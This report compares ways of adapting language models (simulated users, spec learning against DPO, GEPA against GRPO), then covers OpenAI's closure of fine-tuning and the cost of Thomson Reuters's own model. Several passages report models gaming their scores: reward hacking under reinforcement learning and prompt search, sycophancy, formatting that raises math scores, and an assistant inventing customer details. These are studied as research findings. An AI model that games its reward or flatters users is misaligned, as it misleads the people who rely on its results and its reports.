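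Simulated customers have similar faults. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline and an online shop in 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. On a scale where 100 means indistinguishable from people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators gave all their details at once, stayed cooperative and rarely complained when the assistant made a mistake. As a result, the assistant completed more tasks with simulated customers than with real ones. The simulators also rated its service too generously. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

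The headphone shop's assistant could easily do well with simulated customers but fail with real ones. A simulated customer might give the order number, the purchase date and a polite description of the fault in the first email, while a real one might write "still waiting on my money".

Simulated users are still useful for finding clearly broken versions, and for detecting large differences between models if the presentation order is random. They are unreliable for choosing between two similar versions or deciding whether personalisation is worth its cost. Testing on people may also be cheaper than developers assume. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in all, before recruitment fees and staff time. At that rate, 100 people would cost about £1,040. They could make 400 head-to-head comparisons, with a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage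 points, which is enough to distinguish a 64% win rate from an even split, but not a 51% one.

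## Spec learning and GEPA: putting the training signal into a prompt

In PRISM-X, only the fine-tuned models learned from everyone's ratings. Prompt optimisation allows a fairer comparison, because a program uses the kind of data that training uses to search for a better prompt, without changing the model's weights. Spec learning is naturally compared with DPO, since both use preference pairs. GEPA uses scored attempts at a task, so the natural comparison is with GRPO.

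### From preference pairs to written rules

Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, start with a short instruction from the user and about 20 preference pairs. They adapt the method of Inverse Constitutional AI to turn these into a system prompt:

1. A language model reads the pairs and proposes rules that would explain why people chose one answer over the other.
2. Software groups rules with similar meanings and removes duplicates.
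3. A model applies each remaining rule to pairs held back from the first step, showing the answers in both orders, to see whether the rule picks the answer people chose.
4. Software ranks the rules by how often they apply and how often they are right.
5. Another model combines the best rules into a prompt of 150 to 300 words.

Suppose the headphone shop's manager has labelled 20 pairs of replies. For the customer on day 41, she preferred the reply that offers a repair over the one that grants a refund. The first step might produce the rule "offer a warranty repair once the returns period has ended", but also "write longer replies", because the repair offer was longer. If she chose the shorter reply in most of the other pairs, the third step removes the rule about length.

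People can read the finished prompt, which sometimes reveals quirks in the data. In one dataset, the rejected answers are programs with planted bugs. The prompt compiled from it requires keywords and true-or-false values to be "entirely free of typos", which few programmers would think to request. A model trained with DPO could learn the same quirk, but nobody could find it by reading the model's weights.

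The wording of the prompt mattered more than the number of pairs. Across five datasets, a prompt written as a paragraph describing an expert beat DPO 70% of the time on average, while a numbered list made from the same rules beat it 47% of the time. On replies to therapy patients, the paragraph won 60% of the time and the list 11%. Ten pairs did about as well as 50. At $1 to $10 a label, 20 pairs cost $20 to $200, but a company that already has 1,000 pairs gains little by using the other 980. Results on a single dataset could vary widely. On questions about common misconceptions, the prompt made from 20 pairs beat DPO 93% of the time, while the one made from 30 pairs beat it 27% of the time.

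### Spec learning against DPO

For the main comparison, Krishnan and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, an open assistant from Alibaba. They trained one version per dataset with DPO and LoRA on about 1,000 pairs, and gave the unmodified model a prompt compiled from 20 pairs. Another model, GLM-5.1, judged answers to 100 new requests from most datasets. The table gives win rates as percentages.

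| Dataset | Compiled prompt against unmodified model | DPO against unmodified model | Compiled prompt against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 66 | 71 | 83 |
| Code with planted bugs | 71 | 67 | 82 |
| Common misconceptions | 64 | 61 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 78 | 79 | 75 |
| Secure code | 73 | 68 | 73 |
| Therapy replies | 84 | 81 | 71 |
| General helpfulness | 55 | 70 | 58 |
| Average | 70 | 71 | 75 |

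The 75% average is too high because the researchers tried three models as rule-writers and reported the best one for each dataset. With the same rule-writer for every dataset, the compiled prompts beat DPO 69% to 71% of the time.

General helpfulness is the exception. The compiled prompt won 55% of comparisons with the unmodified model, which could be chance, while DPO won 70%. The requests in this dataset have little in common, so a few rules can't cover them. The compiled prompt told the model to be brief and informal, to skip apologies and to recommend specific things, which helps with some requests but is irrelevant to many others. DPO can learn from the preference pairs without having to state what it learns as rules.

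Some of the table's results are also hard to reconcile. The compiled prompts and DPO did equally well on average against the unmodified model, so they should be roughly even against each other. On technical questions DPO did slightly better against the unmodified model, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the compiled prompt would beat DPO 44% of the time. GLM-5.1 picked the compiled prompt 83% of the time. For 13% to 25% of requests, depending on the dataset, the judge's three verdicts formed a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Random verdicts would form a circle 25% of the time, and the rate on general helpfulness was no lower.

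### How far the result depends on the judge

Krishnan and colleagues chose GLM-5.1 as the judge after testing it on pairs with known labels. It picked the right answer for 70% of 20 mathematics pairs, 65% of 40 technical pairs and 60% of 20 pairs on misconceptions. Random guessing would do at least as well as that last score about a quarter of the time. The judge did better on general helpfulness, picking correctly for 75% of 40 pairs, but on therapy replies it returned a readable verdict for only about 30% of comparisons.

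If a judge is right 65% of the time and its mistakes are random, even a model whose answers are always better will win only 65% of comparisons. The compiled prompt won 83% on technical questions, well above that limit. These answers may have differed more obviously than those in the labelled pairs. Otherwise, GLM-5.1 must have been rewarding something that the original labels didn't. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, since adjusting for it changed no result by more than six points.

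In earlier experiments, the team used Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, as the judge. Both judges scored the same setup, in which Gemma also wrote the rules.

| Dataset | Prompt beats DPO, Gemma judging | Prompt beats DPO, GLM-5.1 judging |
|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 64% | 83% |
| Code with planted bugs | 67% | 70% |
| Common misconceptions | 93% | 68% |
| Mathematics | 77% | 72% |
| Secure code | 65% | 70% |
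| Therapy replies | 60% | 65% |
| General helpfulness | 29% | 58% |

The result on general helpfulness reverses when the judge changes. Comparisons with the unmodified model imply about 34%, which is closer to Gemma's 29%.

The researchers also ran a check that relies less on a judge's taste. A model counted how many of the compiled rules each answer satisfied and predicted that people had preferred the answer that satisfied more. These predictions matched the original labels 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 77.3% when the model judged without the rules. Nearly all the improvement came from secure code, where accuracy rose from 45% to 67%. On technical questions and misconceptions, the rules made the predictions slightly worse.

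DPO might also have done better with tuning, since the team used one set of untuned training settings for all seven datasets. No human judged any of the answers. The experiment is decent evidence that 20 pairs can produce a useful prompt for a narrow task, but weak evidence that such a prompt beats DPO.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA stands for Genetic-Pareto. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that call a language model one or more times, perhaps with tools such as a search engine. It starts with a simple prompt and repeats these steps:

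1. Run the system on three training examples and record everything it writes, including its reasoning and tool calls.
2. Score each attempt and collect comments on it, such as an error message or a list of the instructions it broke.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the attempts, the scores and the comments, and have it write a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three examples, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
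5. Test a surviving prompt on a larger validation set and add it to a pool.
6. Choose a prompt from the pool to improve next.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

The choice in step 6 sets GEPA apart from simpler searches because GEPA considers only prompts that are best on at least one validation example. The made-up scores below show how this would work for the headphone shop.

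| Prompt | Late return | Lost parcel | Warranty claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.57 |

Prompt A has the best average, but GEPA also keeps B because it handles the warranty claim best. It drops C, which isn't best on any example. GEPA then picks a prompt to improve at random, with A twice as likely as B because A is best on two examples. A search that always improved the prompt with the best average would never build on what B does well. In tests on four tasks, GEPA's rule raised scores by 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always improving the current best prompt.

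The resulting prompts are long and specific. For example, one system answers questions by searching Wikipedia more than once, and its original instruction for the second search was a single line. GEPA replaced that line with instructions to look for what the first search missed. They include an example in which the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second search should be for the region.

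### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task.

| Task | Unmodified | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (obeying precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
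| PUPA (getting help without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored six points higher than GRPO on average, and higher on every task except AIME. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But no one knows at that point whether a better prompt will turn up, so the full rollout budget is a better basis for comparison. Over the full budget, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. It used most of its rollouts on validation, to compare prompts.

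A program can check the answers in five of the six tasks. PUPA comes closest to measuring a preference. In it, a trusted model removes personal details from a user's request before sending it to a stronger outside model. Half the evaluation measures the quality of the final response, and the other half measures how much private information leaked. GEPA led by five points on PUPA, but one task is weak evidence about preferences in general.

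GRPO was a reasonable baseline but probably not at its best. The researchers trained it with LoRA at rank 16 for 500 steps, tried several settings by hand, and found a similar gap with full fine-tuning on a version of HoVer. But GRPO barely raised the HotpotQA score and slightly lowered the IFBench score, which suggests that training had hardly begun to take effect. The paper reports that the training software accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. If those are the same steps as the 500, GRPO changed the weights only 25 times. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Ai2's GRPO run, which used far more compute and a larger model, nearly doubled Olmo 3 Think's score on IFBench.

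GEPA also works on models whose weights the developer can't change. It raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, from 53.0 to 65.2, and the runs for all six tasks cost $86. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score to 62.0. This suggests that an optimised prompt can keep much of its benefit when a developer switches models.

### Why comments can teach more than scores

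The case for GEPA rests on how much a developer can learn from each attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a right-or-wrong score provides on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.08 when it succeeds one time in a hundred. If it never succeeds, the scores provide nothing.

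If the shop's assistant tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for 90 days and gets a score of 0, GRPO makes every token in that reply less probable, including the polite greeting. It needs many more replies to separate the false promise from the harmless parts. The comment "the reply promised 90 days, but the limit is 30" gives both the mistake and the correction. If the shop has 20 rules and a reply could break any combination of them, a list of the broken ones can carry up to 20 bits. The model that rewrites the prompt can also use its existing knowledge of returns policies to write a general rule after seeing one mistake.

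Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, tested this by having a model find a path between two points in a network, a puzzle it could almost never solve at first. With reinforcement learning alone, the model made almost no progress for about 250 steps. When they alternated reinforcement learning with GEPA, which received comments on where each path went wrong, the model began to succeed after about 50 steps.

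This advantage should shrink for several reasons. Somebody has to write the comments or a program to produce them, and a comment like "not quite right" adds little to a score. A prompt also has limited room, while training can keep adding small corrections to billions of weights. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, so a 400-token prompt holds at most 7,000 bits, and ordinary prose holds far less. Most importantly, some improvements are hard to put into words. Skill at geometry, for example, can't be given to a model in a sentence the way a 30-day limit can.

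### Where prompt search stops working

Competition mathematics is the clearest example. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, found that GEPA raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's score on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1% but left it at 47% on AIME 2025. They explain the difference by splitting the variation in scores into two parts. If a prompt gives a correct answer with probability *p* and the developer samples *M* answers to a problem, chance alone produces a variance of

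*p*(1 − *p*)/*M*.

The rest comes from real differences between prompts, and only that part can guide a search. The real differences were larger than the noise on IFBench but smaller on AIME. With 30 problems, one answer each and a 50% success rate, a prompt's average score has a standard error of 9 points, so a prompt that is truly 2 points better than another will often score worse. Measuring the difference between two such prompts with a standard error of 1 point would take about 5,000 answers for each.

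Adding more training problems didn't help much on AIME, because a prompt that helped with one problem often hurt on another and the effects cancelled out. The researchers did better by training on only the two problems where the choice of prompt mattered most. With those two, a search that used reinforcement learning to write prompts reached 54.0% on AIME 2025. A second pair gave 50.1%, and single problems sometimes lowered the score, so the method depends heavily on the choice of examples. GEPA's prompt contained notes on a particular kind of geometry problem, apparently memorised from the training set.

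Some of the gain from prompt search on mathematics tests can come from formatting. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to give only the final answer and to use exact values instead of decimals, so many answers that had narrowly failed to match the expected ones now matched. This formatting is useful to a business whose software has to read the answers, but it didn't make the model better at mathematics.

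GEPA failed completely in at least one test on sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA as an alternative to training Qwen3 8B to endorse users' actions only when people would. An attempt scored 1 if the model's verdict on the user's action matched a human's, and 0 otherwise. After about 8,000 scored attempts, GEPA hadn't found a prompt better than the original. The hand-written prompts that Pulipaka and colleagues tested had greatly reduced sycophancy, but they only needed to make the models less agreeable overall. Matching people case by case requires judging when agreement is deserved, and a score of 0 or 1 gives the rewriting model little information about how to improve the prompt.

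GEPA can also overfit to a small set of examples. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, ran it on simulated customer service for a phone company with GPT-5.4-mini, and the success rate fell from 19.2% to 17.5%. They then gave a coding agent the logs of 50 attempts and asked it to write a better prompt in one pass, which raised the success rate to 39.2%. The agent wrote programs to count mistakes across all the logs and found, for example, that the assistant had made up details to look up a customer in 16 of the 50 attempts. GEPA read only a few attempts at a time and never addressed this mistake. The coding agent also beat GEPA on household tasks and, narrowly, on retail customer service, but lost on spreadsheets. Each test had only 40 or 50 tasks, so the narrow win is weak evidence. The coding agent's pass cost about $1.60, not counting the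 original attempts, which a company already using an assistant would have in its records.

### Comparisons that include training

*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared GEPA with DPO on five tests with checkable answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 19.4% with no changes, 21.3% with GEPA and 21.0% after DPO. Qwen3.5 9B averaged 41.4%, 43.0% and 40.0% respectively. Neither method helped consistently. GEPA improved scores in only five of the ten combinations of model and test, and DPO in three. DPO had at most 150 training questions, with four of the model's own answers to each, and the paper didn't match the two methods' costs.

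Training did better in other studies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites one by Chang and Chen, in which GRPO won on some tasks, and one by Liu and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning was better at discovering loopholes, a doubtful advantage for anyone who wants reliable behaviour. The paper warns against generalizing from any of these results, since a method may lose either because its search was inefficient or because it could not produce the behaviour it needed. GEPA's search was at fault on the phone company's customers, since the coding agent found a better prompt. Its small gains on AIME seem to reflect a limit on what prompts can do, although the two-problem experiment shows that search was also part of the problem there.

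### Combining prompt search with weight training

Tiwari and colleagues, including GEPA's first author, Lakshya Agrawal, write that prompts alone usually can't match the gains from changing the weights. Their method alternates between optimizing prompts and training the weights. GEPA first produces several good prompts for the current model. Reinforcement learning then trains the weights for six steps, with the attempts at each problem divided equally among those prompts. GEPA then runs again on the updated model.

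The combination matched the best score from reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps, then exceeded it on all three main tasks. On a hard version of HoVer, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the optimised prompts with the original weights 10.6%, and the two together 21.2%. On mathematics, the trained weights accounted for nearly all of the rise from 20.0% to 47.2%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this partly to their mathematics model's poor ability to follow instructions.

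The combined method also changed the model less, with up to 70% less KL divergence from the starting model at the same score, and this left it better able to learn a new task. A model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics barely improved when it was then trained on HoVer, while a model trained with the combined method learned HoVer about as well as a fresh one. For a company that expects to retrain its model every few months, the ability to keep learning could matter more than a few points on one test. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a set of system prompts evolves during reinforcement learning.

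*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-weight model to write prompts for another model. It read ten of the other model's attempts, wrote a prompt, and earned a reward equal to the other model's score with that prompt on the same questions. Its prompts beat GEPA's on puzzles and difficult reasoning questions but scored lower on planning problems, 46.6% to 50.8%. Training tested 12,800 prompts on ten questions each, which required about 128,000 answers from the other model, so the approach makes sense only for someone who needs many prompts. It works with commercial models because only the model that writes the prompts needs training.

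Prompt search can exploit an imperfect score just as training can, but the result is easier to inspect. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), whose title states its main conclusion, compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on the same base model, including on a task about sycophancy. If the shop ran GEPA with customers' thumbs-ups as the score, the new prompt might include "accept the customer's account of events and offer a refund". The manager could find that line in a minute and delete it. Krishnan and colleagues warn that readable rules can look like guarantees, even though the model may not always follow them.

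## What application developers pay: OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning and Thomson Reuters's own model

Developers who build on a commercial model can rewrite the prompt, but they can fine-tune the model only if the provider allows it. In May 2026, OpenAI began closing the service that let customers train their own versions of its models. In August, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and owns the Reuters news agency, launched its own model after spending about $40 million. Most application developers have far less money and far fewer requests, and it has become hard for them to find a cheaper option than prompting.

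### The closure

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Developers uploaded training examples, OpenAI ran the training, and the developers paid to use their private version of the model. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way. OpenAI's list of retirements gives the dates for the closure.

| Date | What changes |
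|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't train any more |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can start a new training job |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down, and fine-tuned versions stop with them |

A company that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will be able to use the resulting model for about a week. OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months.

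OpenAI's closure covers every kind of self-serve training, so it doesn't single out preference pairs. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money they had spent on training was wasted. Much of it probably was, though customers can still use their training data on another model. Example answers should transfer fairly well, but preference pairs may not, since labels on one model's answers can be of little use for another.

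Developers who only prompt also have to move off the old models. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and advises customers to run typical requests through both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its prompt storage service, so customers had to move their stored prompts into their own software. These changes take work, but developers can try a prompt on the new model the same day.

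### Why OpenAI is closing it

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors, and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". As a result, it said, it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning.

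The explanation is plausible, because many companies fine-tuned older models to get a fixed format or a consistent tone, and a current model will often produce both when asked. But OpenAI published no figures to support it, and the company earns money from every token of a long prompt. Some customers also disagree. In another thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates fictional characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 writes that prompting and retrieval (looking up relevant text and adding it to the prompt) didn't produce a consistent personality. This is one person's experience and may not hold for newer models.

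The rival explanation is that OpenAI was short of processors. Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning* (2026) argues that the closure makes sense if processors were extremely scarce, and a developer on OpenAI's forum suspected the same. Custom models can use processors inefficiently. Fetching weights from memory is slow, and a processor can spread that work over many requests only if they all use the same weights. A private model that gets one request a minute has few requests to spread it over. LoRA reduces the problem because customers share the original weights and each adds only a small set of their own, but the provider still has to store, load and test each version.

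Latent Space cites the shortage, but also thinks that about 80% of AI developers were giving up fine-tuning anyway, while leading coding companies such as Cursor and Cognition were doing more reinforcement learning on open models. In Sawers' article, Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, describes the same split: a few companies with their own machine-learning teams train continuously, and everybody else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model they rent.

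OpenAI's account and the processor shortage could both explain the closure, because falling demand would make fine-tuning an obvious service to cut when processors were scarce. Cursor's training is also consistent with OpenAI's account, because a company with its own training team has good reasons to choose an open model, which no provider can withdraw.

### What developers can still buy

In May 2026, according to Sawers, companies could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through its Vertex AI service and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon also sells Nova Forge, which provides partly trained models and the software to continue training them. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Reddit used Nova Forge for moderation, and links to a December 2025 CNBC article that gives a headline price of $100,000 a year.

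Anyone can fine-tune an open model on rented processors. Ai2 assumed $2 per GPU-hour for Olmo 3. Thomson Reuters's figures imply about $5 for Nvidia's B200, a newer and faster processor. At either price, a small company will pay far more for labels, staff and hosting than for the training run.

### When a shorter prompt pays for training

Fine-tuning can save money if the model learns instructions that the developer would otherwise send with every request. If training costs *F* and saves *s* per request, it pays for itself after

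*N* = *F*/*s*

requests. Suppose the headphone shop spends $20,000 on training: $10,000 on labels for 10,000 pairs, $600 on trial runs, and the rest on staff time and testing. The trained model no longer needs the shop's 2,000-token system prompt. At $1 per million tokens, that saves $0.002 per email, so the shop breaks even after 10 million emails. With 100,000 emails a month, that takes more than eight years.

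Prompt caching further weakens the case for training. When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token. If two requests begin with the same 2,000 tokens, those results are identical, so the provider can store them and charge less for the repeated text. The opening text must match exactly, so developers put fixed instructions first and the customer's email last. Stored results also expire, so a prompt used once a day may get no discount.

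If caching cuts the price of the repeated text by 90%, training saves only $0.0002 per email, and the shop needs 100 million emails to break even. The table shows the calculation at other prices.

| Price per million prompt tokens | Requests to break even, no caching | Requests to break even, 90% caching discount |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 100 million | 1 billion |
| $1 | 10 million | 100 million |
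| $5 | 2 million | 20 million |
| $30 | 330,000 | 3.3 million |

GPT-4 cost $30 per million prompt tokens in 2023, the price Lee and colleagues used to estimate the cost of AI labels. At that price and without caching, the shop would have recovered its $20,000 in just over three months. Lower token prices have therefore weakened the case for this use of fine-tuning as much as better models have. However, a developer on OpenAI's forum complained of steep price increases for the company's new models in 2026.

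### Hosting and retraining

The calculation so far assumes that a fine-tuned model costs the same per token as the original, but providers often charge more for fine-tuned models. Suppose each email and its conversation history total 500 tokens, the reply is 300 tokens, and the provider charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

| Setup | Cost per email |
|---|---|
| Long prompt, no caching | $0.0040 |
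| Long prompt, 90% caching discount | $0.0022 |
| Fine-tuned model at the same prices | $0.0020 |
| Fine-tuned model at prices 50% higher | $0.0030 |

With a 50% surcharge, the fine-tuned model saves $0.001 per email compared with an uncached prompt, so it breaks even after 20 million emails instead of 10 million. If the provider caches the prompt, the fine-tuned model in this example costs more per email than prompting at any surcharge above 10%.

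The shop could instead run an open model on a processor of its own. At $5.12 an hour, one B200 costs about $3,740 a month, whether it is busy or idle. The shop's bill for a commercial model with a long prompt would be $400 a month, or $220 with caching. It would need about 935,000 emails a month before the processor became cheaper, or 1.7 million with caching. Those figures leave out the cost of training the model and paying someone to keep it running.

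Training costs also recur when the provider retires the underlying model. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and shuts down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months, and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano just over 12. The shop sends 1.6 million emails in 16 months, so fine-tuning would save it $3,200 in prompt tokens, or $320 with caching, but would cost $20,000. To break even in that time, the shop would need to send 625,000 emails a month without caching, or 6.25 million with it. The next round should be cheaper because the shop would already have its labelling instructions and test emails, but even at half the price it would need to send more than 300,000 emails a month without caching.

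Token savings alone therefore justify training only for very heavily used products. Preventing mistakes can be worth much more. If one reply in a thousand wrongly promises a refund, each promise costs the shop $50, and training stops them all, the shop saves $0.05 per email. That is 25 times the saving on tokens without caching, and the shop recovers its $20,000 in four months.

But the shop can count only mistakes that a better prompt wouldn't have prevented. Before it pays for 10,000 labels, it should try to improve the prompt and test the results, either by hand or with a search such as GEPA, whose runs on six tasks cost $86 in one experiment. It could also have its software block any refund for an order more than 30 days old, which needs no training.

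### Thomson Reuters's $40 million

Thomson Reuters launched its own model, Thomson, in August 2026. Its makers started with Qwen3.5 397B, an open assistant from Alibaba, and trained it further for legal, tax and news work. The project's technical report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the final training run for the larger version took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in processor time, and that the whole project cost about $40 million.

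The final run was therefore little more than 1% of the total. The rest paid for staff, experiments, software, outside suppliers and legal experts. Lorica, who interviewed the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, reports that a core team of roughly 30 scientists and engineers worked for about two years. According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson, its own proprietary LLM* (2026), hundreds of subject experts helped choose what to train, wrote many thousands of example answers and judged the results.

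The $40 million understates what another company would have to pay. Thomson Reuters's chief executive, Steve Hasker, explains in Artificial Lawyer's *TR CEO Steve Hasker on Thomson 1.0* (2026) that it excludes the purchase of Safe Sign, a start-up whose researchers came to Thomson Reuters in 2024. Thomson Reuters also already owned the legal texts it used, whereas a company without decades of edited case law would have to license something similar or do without.

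The company had tried cheaper methods first. Lorica reports that it began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, which made the models better at the tasks they were trained on but worse at others.

### How little of the computing went on preference pairs

Thomson's training combined several methods, and preference fine-tuning used a very small part of the computing. The figures below are based on the processor counts and running times that Chen and colleagues published. The costs use their upper estimate of $450,000 for 87,842 GPU-hours, or $5.12 per GPU-hour.

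| Stage | GPU-hours | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 36,337 | 41% | $186,000 |
| DPO (two stages) | 1,002 | 1% | $5,100 |
| Reinforcement learning (two stages) | 50,504 | 57% | $259,000 |

Continued pretraining trains an existing model to predict more text, as in its original training, so that it learns new facts and vocabulary. Thomson's continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens, selected from a pool of over 19 trillion. Roughly a third were the company's own documents, a third rewritten versions of those documents, and a third general text to stop the model forgetting other subjects.

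It forgot a lot anyway, because the training disrupted skills that Alibaba had added after the original pretraining. The team repaired most of the damage by averaging the new weights with the old ones:

*W* = α*W*<sub>after</sub> + (1 − α)*W*<sub>before</sub>,

where α sets how much of the new training to keep. In their experiments, intensive training followed by a small α worked better than gentle training. With the same amount of later training, the best averaged models beat a version that had skipped continued pretraining, on both legal and general tests. Some of Thomson's improvement therefore came from new knowledge, which preference pairs alone wouldn't have supplied.

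The team next used DPO instead of a separate SFT stage, which had quickly damaged the model's general abilities. The loss still included an SFT term for some kinds of data, which also counters DPO's tendency to make even the chosen answer less probable.

The reinforcement learning used an algorithm related to GRPO. Programs checked what they could, such as whether a citation was real, and prompted language models scored the rest against criteria that experts had refined. The company reserved 32 processors for this scoring throughout the reinforcement learning.

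A judge that gives the same answer a different score each time is useless for training, so the team tested each judge's consistency before using it. They had the judge score each answer several times, then compared how much scores varied between answers with how much they varied for the same answer. If single scores for different answers have a variance of 4 and repeated scores for one answer have a variance of 1, real differences between answers account for the other 3, and the signal-to-noise ratio is √(3/1), or about 1.7. A ratio near zero means the judge is scoring at random. This screening cost much less than having lawyers review every change to a grading prompt, though lawyers still had to check that the judges rewarded the right things.

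### A cheap change in values, and its side effects

The project's clearest case of preference fine-tuning came before the continued pretraining. Thomson Reuters wanted to change how Qwen answered politically sensitive questions, and worked with Imperial College London on a version called Snowdon.

They first averaged the model's internal activity on sensitive questions and on neutral ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They partly removed this direction from the model's weights. Then they used DPO on preference pairs in which the chosen answer followed a public constitution written as an open project. Experts had corrected some of the answers, and open models had rewritten others. The work on the larger model took 210 GPU-hours, or about $1,100 at the same rate.

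The table compares Qwen, Snowdon and Thomson with two models that Thomson Reuters did not train: GLM-5.2, an open model from China, and Claude Opus 4.8. All scores are percentages from the company's own tests.

| Test | Qwen3.5 397B | Snowdon | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 91.0 | 82.8 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
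| Longer legal assignments (Harvey's test) | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

About $1,100 of computing raised Snowdon's neutrality score by 34 points. General ability, which the team tracked with 18 standard tests, stayed within a point of where it started. But Snowdon lost 14 points on the longer legal assignments and 17 on a test of resistance to malicious users, where it fell from 95.9 to 78.8. Thomson's later training recovered nearly all of these losses, at several hundred times the cost. A company that had bought only the $1,100 change would have needed much broader tests to detect them.

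A company can also use a system prompt to tell a model to give even-handed answers, and if it rents the model, it has few other options. Thomson Reuters had another reason to change the weights. It plans to let law firms run its model, Thomson, on their own systems, where the company can't control the prompt.

### What a newer model would have given for nothing

Thomson improved on Qwen by about five points on the legal average. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored within half a point of Thomson on that average without any legal training from Thomson Reuters. A company that had waited and switched to GLM-5.2 would have gained almost as much on these tests. It might have paid more to run the model, and GLM-5.2 scored lower in some areas, such as answering questions that lawyers typed themselves (87.3 against Thomson's 89.2).

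In its launch announcement, Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that expert training produces gains that access to content alone doesn't. A comparison reported by LawNext supports this. The company's model, Thomson, beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 at legal research when all three could search the company's databases, but didn't lead when they had only the web. However, the technical report also covers stronger models, and on its legal research test Thomson scored 88.9, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.8 and Kimi K3 at 89.8. Qwen, the free Alibaba model that Thomson is built on, scored 87.3 before any of the training, so most of Thomson's ability on that test came from Qwen.

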